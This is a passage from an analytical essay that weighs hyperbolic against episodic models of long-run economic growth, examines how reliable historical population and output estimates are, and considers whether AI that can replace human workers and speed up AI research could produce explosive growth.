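| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times as fast |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 0.043% | 0.024% | about half as fast |

Changing this one uncertain number can turn a strong acceleration into a slowdown. McEvedy and Jones also chose it partly because it fit a curve. Guinnane reports that they defended their estimate for 1 CE because it suited "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Caldwell and Schindlmayr, two historians of these estimates, call this "a dangerous circularity".

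Guinnane takes the remark to mean that McEvedy and Jones believed in a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages. If so, they built the steady farming era of the episodic model into the data. But people often use "exponential" loosely for any curve that gets steeper. If McEvedy and Jones did too, they may have built in some acceleration instead. Either way, a researcher who tests the two models on these figures is partly testing what McEvedy and Jones already believed.

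### Garfinkel's test and the replies to it

In his 2020 review, Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700 only, to see whether growth had accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero means steady exponential growth, and the interval includes zero, so the data neither establish acceleration nor rule it out.

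If this is the usual 95% interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the data are about five times as probable with an exponent of zero as with an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 1, roughly Kremer's estimate, fits the data far worse.

Roodman objected that the review focused on the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to output (B = 1), but growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero, so evidence against B = 1 counts only against Kremer's version of the model. Garfinkel accepted this and suggested that, with perfect data, the hyperbolic model should yield an exponent not significantly below 0.5 for 5000 BCE to 1700. His own interval only just includes that value. He also said that he had treated random shocks more simply than Roodman had, and that the data were too poor for him to give his result much weight in either direction.

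Christiano thought it a mistake to compare growth rates period by period, because short-term noise and measurement error can hide a long-term change. He preferred to compare dates that are far apart. His example was a fivefold rise in population between 1 CE and 1700. At the same pace, population would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years. Since there were about 170 million people in 1 CE, the world would have had only 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE, compared with the usual estimate of 4 million. Kremer's figures imply a rise of slightly less than fourfold by 1700, but even that pace would leave only about 65,000 people in 10,000 BCE. The early population estimates are poor, but they are unlikely to be that far off, so growth must have sped up.

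This argument is convincing up to a point, but farming spread after 10,000 BCE, so the episodic model also implies a speed-up in that period. The result also depends on the dates chosen. Christiano acknowledges that if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years. The standard figures show a 42-fold rise, and it is much easier to believe that they are wrong by that much.

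A fairer test of the episodic model starts around 5000 BCE, when farming began to dominate in Hanson's reconstruction. By Kremer's figures, population grew 2.5-fold between 1 CE and 1500. Projecting that pace back to 5000 BCE gives 8 million people, a reasonable starting population for a farming era. The same projection gives 92 million in 1000 BCE, nearly twice Kremer's figure, but estimates that old could be wrong by about that much. Christiano's calculation therefore doesn't rule out a farming era with steady growth.

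### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also track ancient populations by radiocarbon-dating remains such as charcoal and bone and counting how many survive from each period. More remains suggest more people. Unlike the atlas figures, these counts do not depend on anyone's view of how population ought to have grown.

Garfinkel collected studies of this kind for several regions. The studies typically describe a surge in growth within a particular millennium, when intensive agriculture began in the region. Roodman called this his favourite part of the review, because it suggests that the agricultural revolution, like the industrial one, brought distinct accelerations in different places. Regional data are valuable here because adding together surges from different dates could make them look like one smooth acceleration in the world total.

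Christiano was more sceptical. Two exponentials might fit each region, but the exponentials differed between regions, and he could find no fixed event that marked the start of "intensive agriculture". Some regions had farmed for a long time before their surge. If researchers date intensive agriculture by the rise in population, it cannot also explain that rise. He also doubted that the method works when people are changing how they live. A village may leave more datable remains than a band of hunters of the same size, so settling down could look like population growth.

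Garfinkel conceded he did not know whether researchers had drawn the dividing lines after seeing the data. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for choosing between the models, and that the other ancient data sets were probably useless for this.

### When the industrial acceleration began

The data improve after 1500 but are harder to interpret, because any acceleration could be part of a continuous trend or the start of a new era. Christiano argues that growth clearly accelerated continuously in this better-documented period, and that a sum of three exponentials fits the data very badly. Garfinkel replies that a change of era could easily take a few centuries, especially as new methods spread from country to country. The one-off introduction of crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, may also have caused much of the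 population growth after 1500.

Roodman tested his model on this period by fitting it to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and comparing its forecast with the 1820 figure. Output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, with a p-value of about 0.1, which means the model gives roughly a one in ten chance of a result that extreme. When he fitted the model to the whole series, the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 lay progressively higher within the predicted range, well before the shortfall since 1960. He concluded that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

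A one-in-ten result is weak evidence, and the episodic model would not necessarily have done better. If the farming era had continued, output in 1820 would have been far lower than it was. To forecast the rise, the model would have needed a probability, stated before 1700, that a new era would begin, and an estimate of how fast output would grow in it.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates productivity in England from 1250, using the country's unusually good records of wages and population. With a fixed amount of land, more workers normally means lower wages. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth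 century, wages and population began to rise together.

From this pattern, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The rates depend on the method. An earlier version of *When Did Growth Begin?* put them at about 3% and 6%, and a simpler calculation that leaves out capital gives 4% and 19%. The economist Gregory Clark, using different data, found that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Economists therefore disagree about whether productivity rose at all over four centuries, even in one of the best-documented countries.

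Productivity that stays flat for 350 years and then starts to grow looks more like a new era than a continuous acceleration. But Bouscasse and colleagues let average growth change at only two dates, one of which they fixed at 1810, so a gradual acceleration would also have shown up as steps. They give only a 60% probability that the earlier change came before 1640. They also can't rule out slow growth in the Middle Ages, because their estimates have a margin of error well above the productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500.

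England is also a single country, so its productivity could have jumped while the world's rose smoothly. Still, if the industrial transition was under way there by 1600, a test on data up to 1700 may include the transition's first century. Signs of acceleration in such a test would not necessarily mean that growth was accelerating within the farming era.

### The penalty for extra parameters

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data. Roodman illustrates this with the Manhattan skyline, which would "fit" the history of population if every gap between the two counted as error. To compare the models fairly, we need to specify how errors arise, so that we can calculate how probable the data are under each model.

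Bayesian statistics has a built-in penalty for extra parameters. A model's likelihood is an average over all the values its parameters might take, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose one parameter has ten equally probable values and only one of them fits the data. The average likelihood is then about a tenth of the likelihood at that value. To match a simpler model that lacks this parameter, the model has to make the data about ten times as probable at that value as the simpler model does.

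Roodman's model has four parameters, while Hanson's has eight. The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation, divides the best likelihood by the square root of the number of observations, once for each parameter. With 54 data points, as in Hanson's series, four extra parameters reduce the likelihood by a factor of about 2,900. The real penalty is probably smaller, because authors copied figures from one another and the 54 points are therefore not independent observations.

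Christiano therefore gives continuous acceleration the higher prior. He thinks people take separate eras seriously mainly because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden changes. Garfinkel replies that historians' accounts rest on much more than estimates of world output, and should count for at least as much as a preference for simple models. He also distrusts hyperbolic curves in general, because they are often the simplest fit when a quantity's growth has recently surged, even though he expects that most such surges reflect a one-off change.

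An episodic model does not need eight parameters. In an online discussion of phase transitions and AGI, a critic of the hyperbolic model sketched a version with five:

- the average number of doublings in an era
- the typical speed-up from one era to the next
- how much these speed-ups vary
- the size of the random fluctuations in yearly growth
- how smoothly one era gives way to another

The number of doublings in an era follows an exponential distribution, so each doubling carries the same chance of a transition, as on the doubling clock. The model then has only one more parameter than Roodman's, and the penalty on 54 observations falls from 2,900 to about 7. But this smaller penalty understates the model's flexibility, because the length and speed of each actual era are still unknown, and a proper calculation would have to average over those too.

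The sketch was not fitted to data. One could compare it with the hyperbolic model by fitting both to the history before each century, having each forecast the next hundred years, and adding up their scores. The critic conceded that the hyperbolic model might do better on this test, but expected it to do worse at forecasting sudden surges, in which output grows more than eightfold in the time its previous doubling took. History contains at most two such surges, so even testing the models on them might not show which is better.

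### How doubtful data weaken a likelihood ratio

The doubts about the data can enter the calculation directly. Suppose some evidence, taken at face value, is five times as probable under the episodic model as under the hyperbolic one. This is about the ratio that Garfinkel's regression gives for an exponent of zero over 0.5. Suppose also that there is a one-third chance that the data tell us nothing about which model is right, which is his estimate for the radiocarbon evidence. If the data are informative, the ratio is 5, and if they are not, it is 1. The weighted average is:

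2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.67

A ratio of 5 to 1 therefore shrinks to about 3.7 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would give the episodic model a probability of 79% instead of 83%. If the data had an 80% chance of being useless, which may be closer to Garfinkel's view of the population figures, the ratio would be 1.8 to 1 and the probability 64%.

This simple average relies on an assumption about what useless data would look like. It is correct if they would show the observed pattern as rarely as good data would under the hyperbolic model. But useless data might produce the pattern more easily. Researchers who expect a surge when intensive agriculture begins, for example, may find one whatever really happened. If useless data would show the pattern as often as good data would under the episodic model, the probability of the pattern under the hyperbolic model is higher, and the ratio becomes:

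5 / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5) = 2.1

On this assumption, a one-third chance that the data are useless also keeps the ratio below 3 to 1, however strong the evidence appears. A pattern that seemed to favour separate eras by 1,000 to 1 would raise their probability from 50% to no more than 75%. Better evidence about whether the figures are reliable could raise that limit, but more elaborate statistical analysis of the same figures could not.

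## What the steady growth of the last 150 years counts for

The growth record is most reliable for the last 150 years, where it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient populations. Over that time, growth in the richest countries hardly changed, while world growth rose until about 1960 and then slowed. A long stretch of steady growth is very surprising under the hyperbolic model but fairly ordinary under the episodic one.

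### A miss for the hyperbolic model

With B = 0.55, each doubling of output should multiply the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so three doublings should roughly triple it. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* points out that world output doubled three times in the half-century after 1965, while annual growth fell from about 6% to about 3.5%. Under the hyperbolic rule, annual growth should have risen to almost 19%.

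The decline is gentler when growth is averaged over whole doublings of output. In DeLong's estimates, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, so growth averaged 4.7% a year. The doublings before and after it each took 20 years, so growth averaged 3.5%. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that the world produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year. But even starting from 4.7%, three doublings should have raised growth to about 15%.

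Starting from the peak of the post-war boom exaggerates how far growth has fallen short of the prediction. Roodman's fitted curve puts growth at about 7% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

The commenter says a fall in growth over three doublings appears to be unprecedented, and suggests that growth has already passed its all-time peak. But Roodman's series contains only about twelve doublings before 1965, which gives four separate stretches of three to compare it with.

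Official statistics might be missing an acceleration because they handle new products badly. Nobody can say, for example, what a smartphone would have cost in 1990. Davidson replies that figures for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same fault, so correcting it might not raise recent growth relative to earlier growth. He adds that when economists have tried to measure what people would pay for free services such as email, the amounts were too small to change GDP growth much. The error would also have to be enormous to hide growth of 7% a year, which would nearly quadruple output in twenty years, whereas the recorded rise was about twofold.

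Earlier forecasts of an acceleration have also failed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates growth between 1300 and 1950 to infinite output in the later twentieth century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected growth to accelerate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* checks his forecast against what appear to be American figures and finds only two years with real growth above 3.5%. These were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic recession.

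Christiano favours continuous acceleration, but in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he places the recent slowdown in the tails of what that model predicts. Suppose the model gives the slowdown a one-in-ten chance. If transitions come once every six doublings on average, the episodic model gives a 61% chance of three doublings without one. The evidence then favours the episodic model by about six to one, which would move someone from even odds to 86% confidence in it. Hanson's fitted model would gain less support, because it also predicted that growth would keep rising.

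### Six quiet doublings

World output has doubled about six times since 1870. Updating Jeffreys' prior on the two past transitions gives an average rate close to one transition per six doublings. At one per six, the chance of six doublings without a transition is e^(−1), or about 37%.

The steady growth of the last 150 years is weak evidence against another transition. It was certain if no faster mode of growth exists and had a probability of 0.37 if one does, so the likelihood ratio in favour of no faster mode is 1/0.37, or 2.7. A forecaster who in 1870 gave a 20% chance that no faster mode exists should now give about 40%. Someone who arrives at 20% today after looking at the recent record has already used this evidence, so their figure needs no further adjustment. The ratio is smaller if the Industrial Revolution was still spreading until about 1960, because only about the last three doublings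 then count as steady growth.

The six doublings are also among the 15.5 used to calculate the 46% chance of a transition in the next century. The table shows how that chance changes with the number of times the forecaster counts the six doublings, assuming Jeffreys' prior and two transitions.

| The six quiet doublings | Length of the record in doublings | Chance of a transition in the next century |
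|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9.5 | 61% |
| Counted once | 15.5 | 46% |
| Counted twice, by mistake | 21.5 | 37% |

On the calendar clock, the last 150 years are only about 1% of the record, so the chance of a transition is 2.1% with or without them.

A commenter on Garfinkel's review explains why the same years count so differently depending on the clock. If the chance of an acceleration depends on the current growth rate, a period without one counts for more when the economy is growing fast. By Kremer's figures, population took about 2,500 years to double between 10,000 and 1000 BCE, so 150 years was only 0.06 of a doubling. If transitions come once per six doublings on average, 150 years in that era had a 99% chance of passing without one, compared with 37% for the 150 years since 1870. Quiet years at the end of the record therefore count about a hundred times as much as those at the start.

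The commenter was restating a disagreement between Christiano, who ties accelerations to the current growth rate, and Garfinkel, whose regressions weight every year equally.

Even with this extra weight, six doublings of the economy without a transition are too few to make another one unlikely, if time is measured in doublings. Karnofsky guesses on Cold Takes that a forecast based on separate eras would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. A 46% chance of a tenfold rise in growth is consistent with his guess, but it drops to about 27% if there is also a 40% chance that no faster growth mode exists.

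An invention can completely change daily life without causing a growth transition. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* observes that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed the material world while American growth stayed near 2% a year. Growth might have slowed without them.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

According to Davidson, the feedback loop between output, people and ideas broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The number of researchers kept rising, but no longer because output was rising.

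A type of theory called a semi-endogenous growth model shows why this would produce steady growth. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers. The models assume that each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last. In a simple version:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^φ

Here c is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kremer estimated that a 1% improvement in technology used to support about 3% more people. If R was proportional to population, it was also proportional to A^3, so the growth rate was proportional to A^(3−φ). With φ = 2, for example, the growth rate would double every time technology doubled.

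Once population stops responding to output, the number of researchers, R, grows at a rate n that doesn't depend on output. Technology then grows at a constant rate only if A^φ grows as fast as R, which means technology must grow at n/φ. With φ = 2 and 4% more researchers each year, that is 2% a year. If technology grew faster, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers rose, and growth would slow toward this rate. If it grew more slowly, growth would speed up toward it. Steady growth therefore doesn't require a coincidence, contrary to what Roodman's simulations suggest.

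The formula also shows why the idea-based account doesn't require growth to have risen in step with world population, which has more than quadrupled since 1900. More people may produce more ideas, but when ideas get harder to find, it takes a growing number of researchers just to keep growth constant.

The dates fit reasonably well. Economic growth in the richest countries stopped rising around 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall. World economic growth stopped rising around 1960, and world population growth peaked in the 1960s.

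If this explanation is right, the hyperbolic model's failure to predict recent growth is only weak evidence against its description of earlier history, because the feedback loop it describes had stopped working by then. The likelihood ratio of six against the model should therefore shrink towards one. Demographers can measure the fall in birth rates without using GWP data, so it wasn't invented to rescue the model.

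But the same explanation undermines the forecast, because a curve fitted mostly to years when the loop was working can't be used to predict when it will start working again. Davidson would trust Roodman's projection only if output limited population again, as it might with advanced AI, human cloning or a return to subsistence living. Until then, the model is at best a guide to how fast growth might rise once the loop restarts.

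Roodman's equations can also produce explosive growth with a constant population, if society reinvests enough in everything else. Davidson notes that this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the last century.

The broken-loop explanation has its own weakness, because it requires φ to be fairly small. If φ were above 3 in the example, ideas would have become harder to find so quickly that growth would have slowed even while population still followed output. Garfinkel found a related problem, which is that Kremer's model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. He suggests instead that the growth rate rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and then settled at a new level, in which case a powerful loop may never have existed.

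### Starting the forecast from actual growth

A forecaster can also correct Roodman's projection without a theory of population by starting the model from the world's actual growth rate. Davidson did this in two ways, both of which he calls hacky.

A short calculation shows roughly what to expect. In the hyperbolic model, an economy growing at rate g has 1/(B × g) years left before output becomes infinite. The time needed to go from growth rate g₁ to g₂ is the difference between two such waits:

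(1/g₁ − 1/g₂) / B

The formula gives (14.3 − 3.3)/0.55, or 20 years, for growth to rise from 7% to 30%, and 85 years for it to rise from 2% to 30%. Davidson's figures come from the full model with random shocks, and most are a few years later than the formula's.

| Growth rate in 2020 | Years until 30% growth, by the formula | Date by the formula | Davidson's median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (the model's own figure) | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
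| 3.5% (recent world average) | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 3% | 55 | 2075 | |
| 2% (recent frontier average) | 85 | 2105 | 2110, or 2120 to 2140 |

The two answers in the last row come from different corrections. Davidson got the earlier date by multiplying the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every moment. The later range comes from a multiplier that depends on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

The uncorrected model gives such an early date because it skips the slowest part of the acceleration. Growth has to rise about 3.5-fold to get from 2% to 7%, and about 3.5-fold again to reach 24%. According to the formula, the first rise takes 65 years and the second only 18. Davidson objects that Roodman's model treats the first rise as already complete.

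The 3% and 3.5% rows suit a GWP forecast better than the 2% row, which describes only the richest economies. With them, the median date for explosive growth falls in the last third of this century, about thirty years later than in the original model. The 2% row, which moves the median past 2100, makes sense for someone who expects population growth and catch-up by poorer countries to fade. Davidson gives the adjusted forecasts more weight than the original, but warns that they overcorrect if growth has been unusually slow in recent decades.

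All these dates still assume that growth will resume its old acceleration at once. Starting from 3% in 2020, for example, the formula puts world growth at 4% around 2035. If population growth drove the acceleration and no longer responds to output, there is no reason to expect that rise, and the corrected dates are also too early.

### The case for stagnation

In the semi-endogenous model, technology cannot keep growing at a steady rate unless the number of researchers keeps growing too. Forecasters commonly assume world population will level off. If it does, the number of researchers can still grow for a while as a larger share of workers go into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

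The table continues the earlier example, with φ = 2 and technology growing at 2% a year at the start.

| Number of researchers | Growth after 25 years | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Technology after 100 years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 4% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7.4 times |
| Stays constant | 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.2 times |
| Falls 1% a year | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.9 times |

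If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. If the number falls by 1% a year forever, technology never exceeds about 2.2 times its present level. How fast progress slows depends on φ, which nobody knows precisely.

*Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* reports that economists generally predict a continual decline in growth rates. The commenter on Christiano's post cites a 2017 report by the accountancy firm PwC and a review of long-term projections published by the OECD, and says that neither projects that growth will be accelerating by 2050. Such projections usually take population and technology as inputs rather than modelling them, so the results largely reflect what the forecasters assumed about both.

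Direct evidence that innovation is slowing is harder to judge. One count, based on Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science, shows a roughly fivefold drop in innovations per person. But Asimov may have missed recent discoveries whose importance was not yet clear. A real drop per person would not be decisive either, since the idea-based models predict one even when growth is steady.

Christiano argues that extending forty years of slowing growth into the indefinite future is more speculative than extending the long historical curve. He says that living through a trend only makes it feel like common sense. This is a fair reply to someone who simply extends the recent trend, but it is less effective against the semi-endogenous argument, which gives a reason for the slowdown and would predict one from falling birth rates alone.

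A gradual slowdown would also avoid the physical limit that Karnofsky describes. In the example with a constant number of researchers, technology after 8,200 years would be only about 18 times as advanced as it is now.

Stagnation would also lower the forecast on the doubling clock. If world growth averaged 1% a year, output would double only 1.4 times by the 2120s, and the chance of a transition under Jeffreys' prior would fall from 46% to 20%.

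## Whether past transitions are a guide to one driven by AI

Every base rate for growth transitions depends on the next one belonging to the same class as the last two. The 46% chance for the coming century and the 2.1% are both calculated as if farming, industry and whatever comes next were products of one process with one underlying rate. If AI would change growth in a quite different way, counting past transitions is little help in predicting when it will do so.

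### Outside and inside views

An outside view is a forecast based only on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the details of the case itself. For example, a builder who plans a kitchen step by step may expect it to take six weeks, which is an inside view. If the builder's last ten kitchens took about ten weeks each, the outside view is ten weeks. Forecasts from base rates for growth transitions are outside views, and forecasts from economic models of AI are inside views.

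Roodman warns that there is no sharp line between forecasting from the historical record and forecasting from a theory of how change happens. His own model forecasts from the whole growth record without any details about AI, but its equations come from a theory of how societies reinvest output. Even a simple count of past events requires deciding which events are similar, and that takes some idea of how a transition driven by AI would work.

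AI could equally be classed as a major invention. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers brought no acceleration in growth, so Laplace's rule gives AI a 1 in 6 chance of bringing one. Adding sixteen lesser inventions that also brought none would cut this to 1 in 22. Erdil and Besiroglu accept the argument for a typical new technology, such as fusion power. They think AI that could do most human jobs is an exception, because labour plays a special role in growth.

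### When output can buy workers

Labour is a key input to production, but a rich country cannot get more of it by investing, as it can with factories. In farming societies, extra output led to more people, who in turn produced more output. AI that could do people's work would restore this feedback loop, because firms could spend output on computers that act as extra workers and researchers. This is Davidson's main argument for taking explosive growth seriously.

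A short calculation shows why growth would accelerate. Let K be the stock of everything that investment can increase, and A the level of technology:

output = A × K^β

Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Investment also funds research, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, a rise of 25%. Doubling both K and research effort therefore eventually multiplies output by 2^(β+0.32). If β + 0.32 exceeds 1, output more than doubles, so the economy can more than double its inputs the next time, and growth speeds up. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, sustains it.

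| Economy | What investment or extra output can increase | β | Output after doubling it, and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Machines and buildings | about 0.4 | 1.65 times |
| Farming, with land fixed | People | about 0.67 | 1.98 times |
| AI can do all work | Machines and workers | up to 1 | 2.5 times |

The value of 1 in the last row is based on the assumption that doubling every physical input doubles output, as building a second copy of the whole economy would.

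The middle row fits poorly with the claim that AI would restore an old loop. With Kremer's high figure of one third for land's share of output, the loop falls just short of accelerating, although growth did accelerate. A smaller share would put it above the threshold. Research may also have been more productive in the past, or population may not have been the main cause. The case for explosive growth from AI rests on the last row, so it doesn't require the old loop to have worked as Kremer thought. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would find the basic picture persuasive even if their growth theory explained history badly.

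This condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast it gets. To estimate the speed, Erdil and Besiroglu use a second model, which doesn't rely on past transitions and assumes that technology doesn't improve. Growth exceeds 30% a year if society invests a fifth of its output and an AI that can replace an average American worker costs no more than about $15,000. They get roughly that cost by assuming that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second and that software could match its efficiency. If the brain performs ten times as many, the AI costs $150,000, and society would have to invest its entire output. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

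### The tasks that remain

The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report, thought 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. In 2018, a single combine harvester in Illinois brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Machines like this made food so cheap that farming shrank from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent. Things that become easy to produce also become cheap, and the economy comes to consist mostly of everything else, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Self-driving cars would replace drivers without getting passengers across town any faster. An AI physicist that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait years for one.

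Jones also objects to comparing growth rates by their ratio. If growth was once close to zero, it has since risen to 3% by an almost infinite factor, which would seem to make any future rate plausible. Davidson agrees that the ratio is sensitive to ancient growth rates, and proposes using only rates that lasted for several consecutive doublings of output, which rules out arbitrarily low ones.

How much bottlenecks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily an economy can use more of one thing in place of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". (This Jones is Charles Jones, another growth economist.) If AI became infinitely productive at some tasks, and the others made up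 a share f of the economy, output would be multiplied by:

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula, but in their main version the workers and machines that AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/f.

| Share of the economy automated | σ | Output if the other tasks stay as they are | Output if freed workers and machines move to them |
|---|---|---|---|
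| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

A decade of 30% growth requires output to rise almost 14-fold, but even a 100-fold gain would not count as explosive growth if it took a century. Jones and Tonetti's example of automating all cognitive work is in the top row, and Erdil and Besiroglu's main example is in the bottom one. The two pairs agree on the equation but disagree about its inputs, above all how much of the economy AI will automate. They also differ on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure substitution between capital and labour, which may differ from substitution between tasks.

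In his reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggests a way to raise output without much new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times average world income. If AI let everyone consume that much within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. AI could plausibly do this for medical advice or tutoring, which it could supply in any quantity, but less plausibly for houses in the best locations, which rich people also buy.

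### Two simulations and a choice of class

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than workers, as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

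The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are probably too early. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a reply published in July 2026, puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. The reply forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

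The slow version is less firmly based on history than it appears. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over workers shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The two simulations also differ because one assumes AI is typical of American business and the other assumes it is typical of computers. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will end 150 years of steady 2% growth, though he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

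History also gives a base rate for new bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the growth rate has risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the farming era, and that one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. The formula for growth transitions, with a = 0, then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before the growth rate rises tenfold again, or 54% with Jeffreys' prior instead.

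They lower their estimate after looking at particular possible limits. Built-up land, for example, could expand about 67-fold before it covered all the habitable land on Earth. If land use grew in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up that land in 16 years, so this limit could end explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

Sceptics can also argue that the earlier transitions had other causes. Farming spread without any machine that could replace people, and Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution depends on English wages and coal. If these causes have nothing in common with AI, both the 46% and the 2.1% lose their basis, and forecasters have to rely on direct evidence about AI.

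### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that information technology was accelerating economic growth. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes the model from an earlier version of the paper. In that model, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, computers can make up for the shortage of workers. Capital earns a growing share of income and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

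Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, by Hanson's account, and productivity growth was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the work, reports that Nordhaus concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

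The capital share has risen since. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and at 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at its average pace from 2000 to 2023, it would reach 100% around 2170, which still fits Nordhaus's conclusion.

The tests are good evidence that no acceleration of this kind was under way, but much weaker evidence about one that cannot start until AI can replace most workers. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that eventually automates every task and one that never automates the last 3% follow indistinguishable paths for 75 years. Growth then explodes in the first economy and fades in the second. Growth statistics from those 75 years would provide almost no evidence about which of the two economies they came from.

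### Evidence from 2026

AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with what AI systems can do, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

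The effect on AI research itself is larger. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, the answer depends on the product of three responses:

- **Research effort to better algorithms.** Both roughly triple each year, so they set this response to 1.
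- **Better algorithms to more capable AI.** Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. In the units of the model, the response is 6.5.
- **More capable AI to research effort.** This is the least certain of the three. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

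For the third response, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. That implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

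Different inputs could easily change the result. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research effort were still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. But research effort has probably sped up too, which would raise the threshold again. In a note published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

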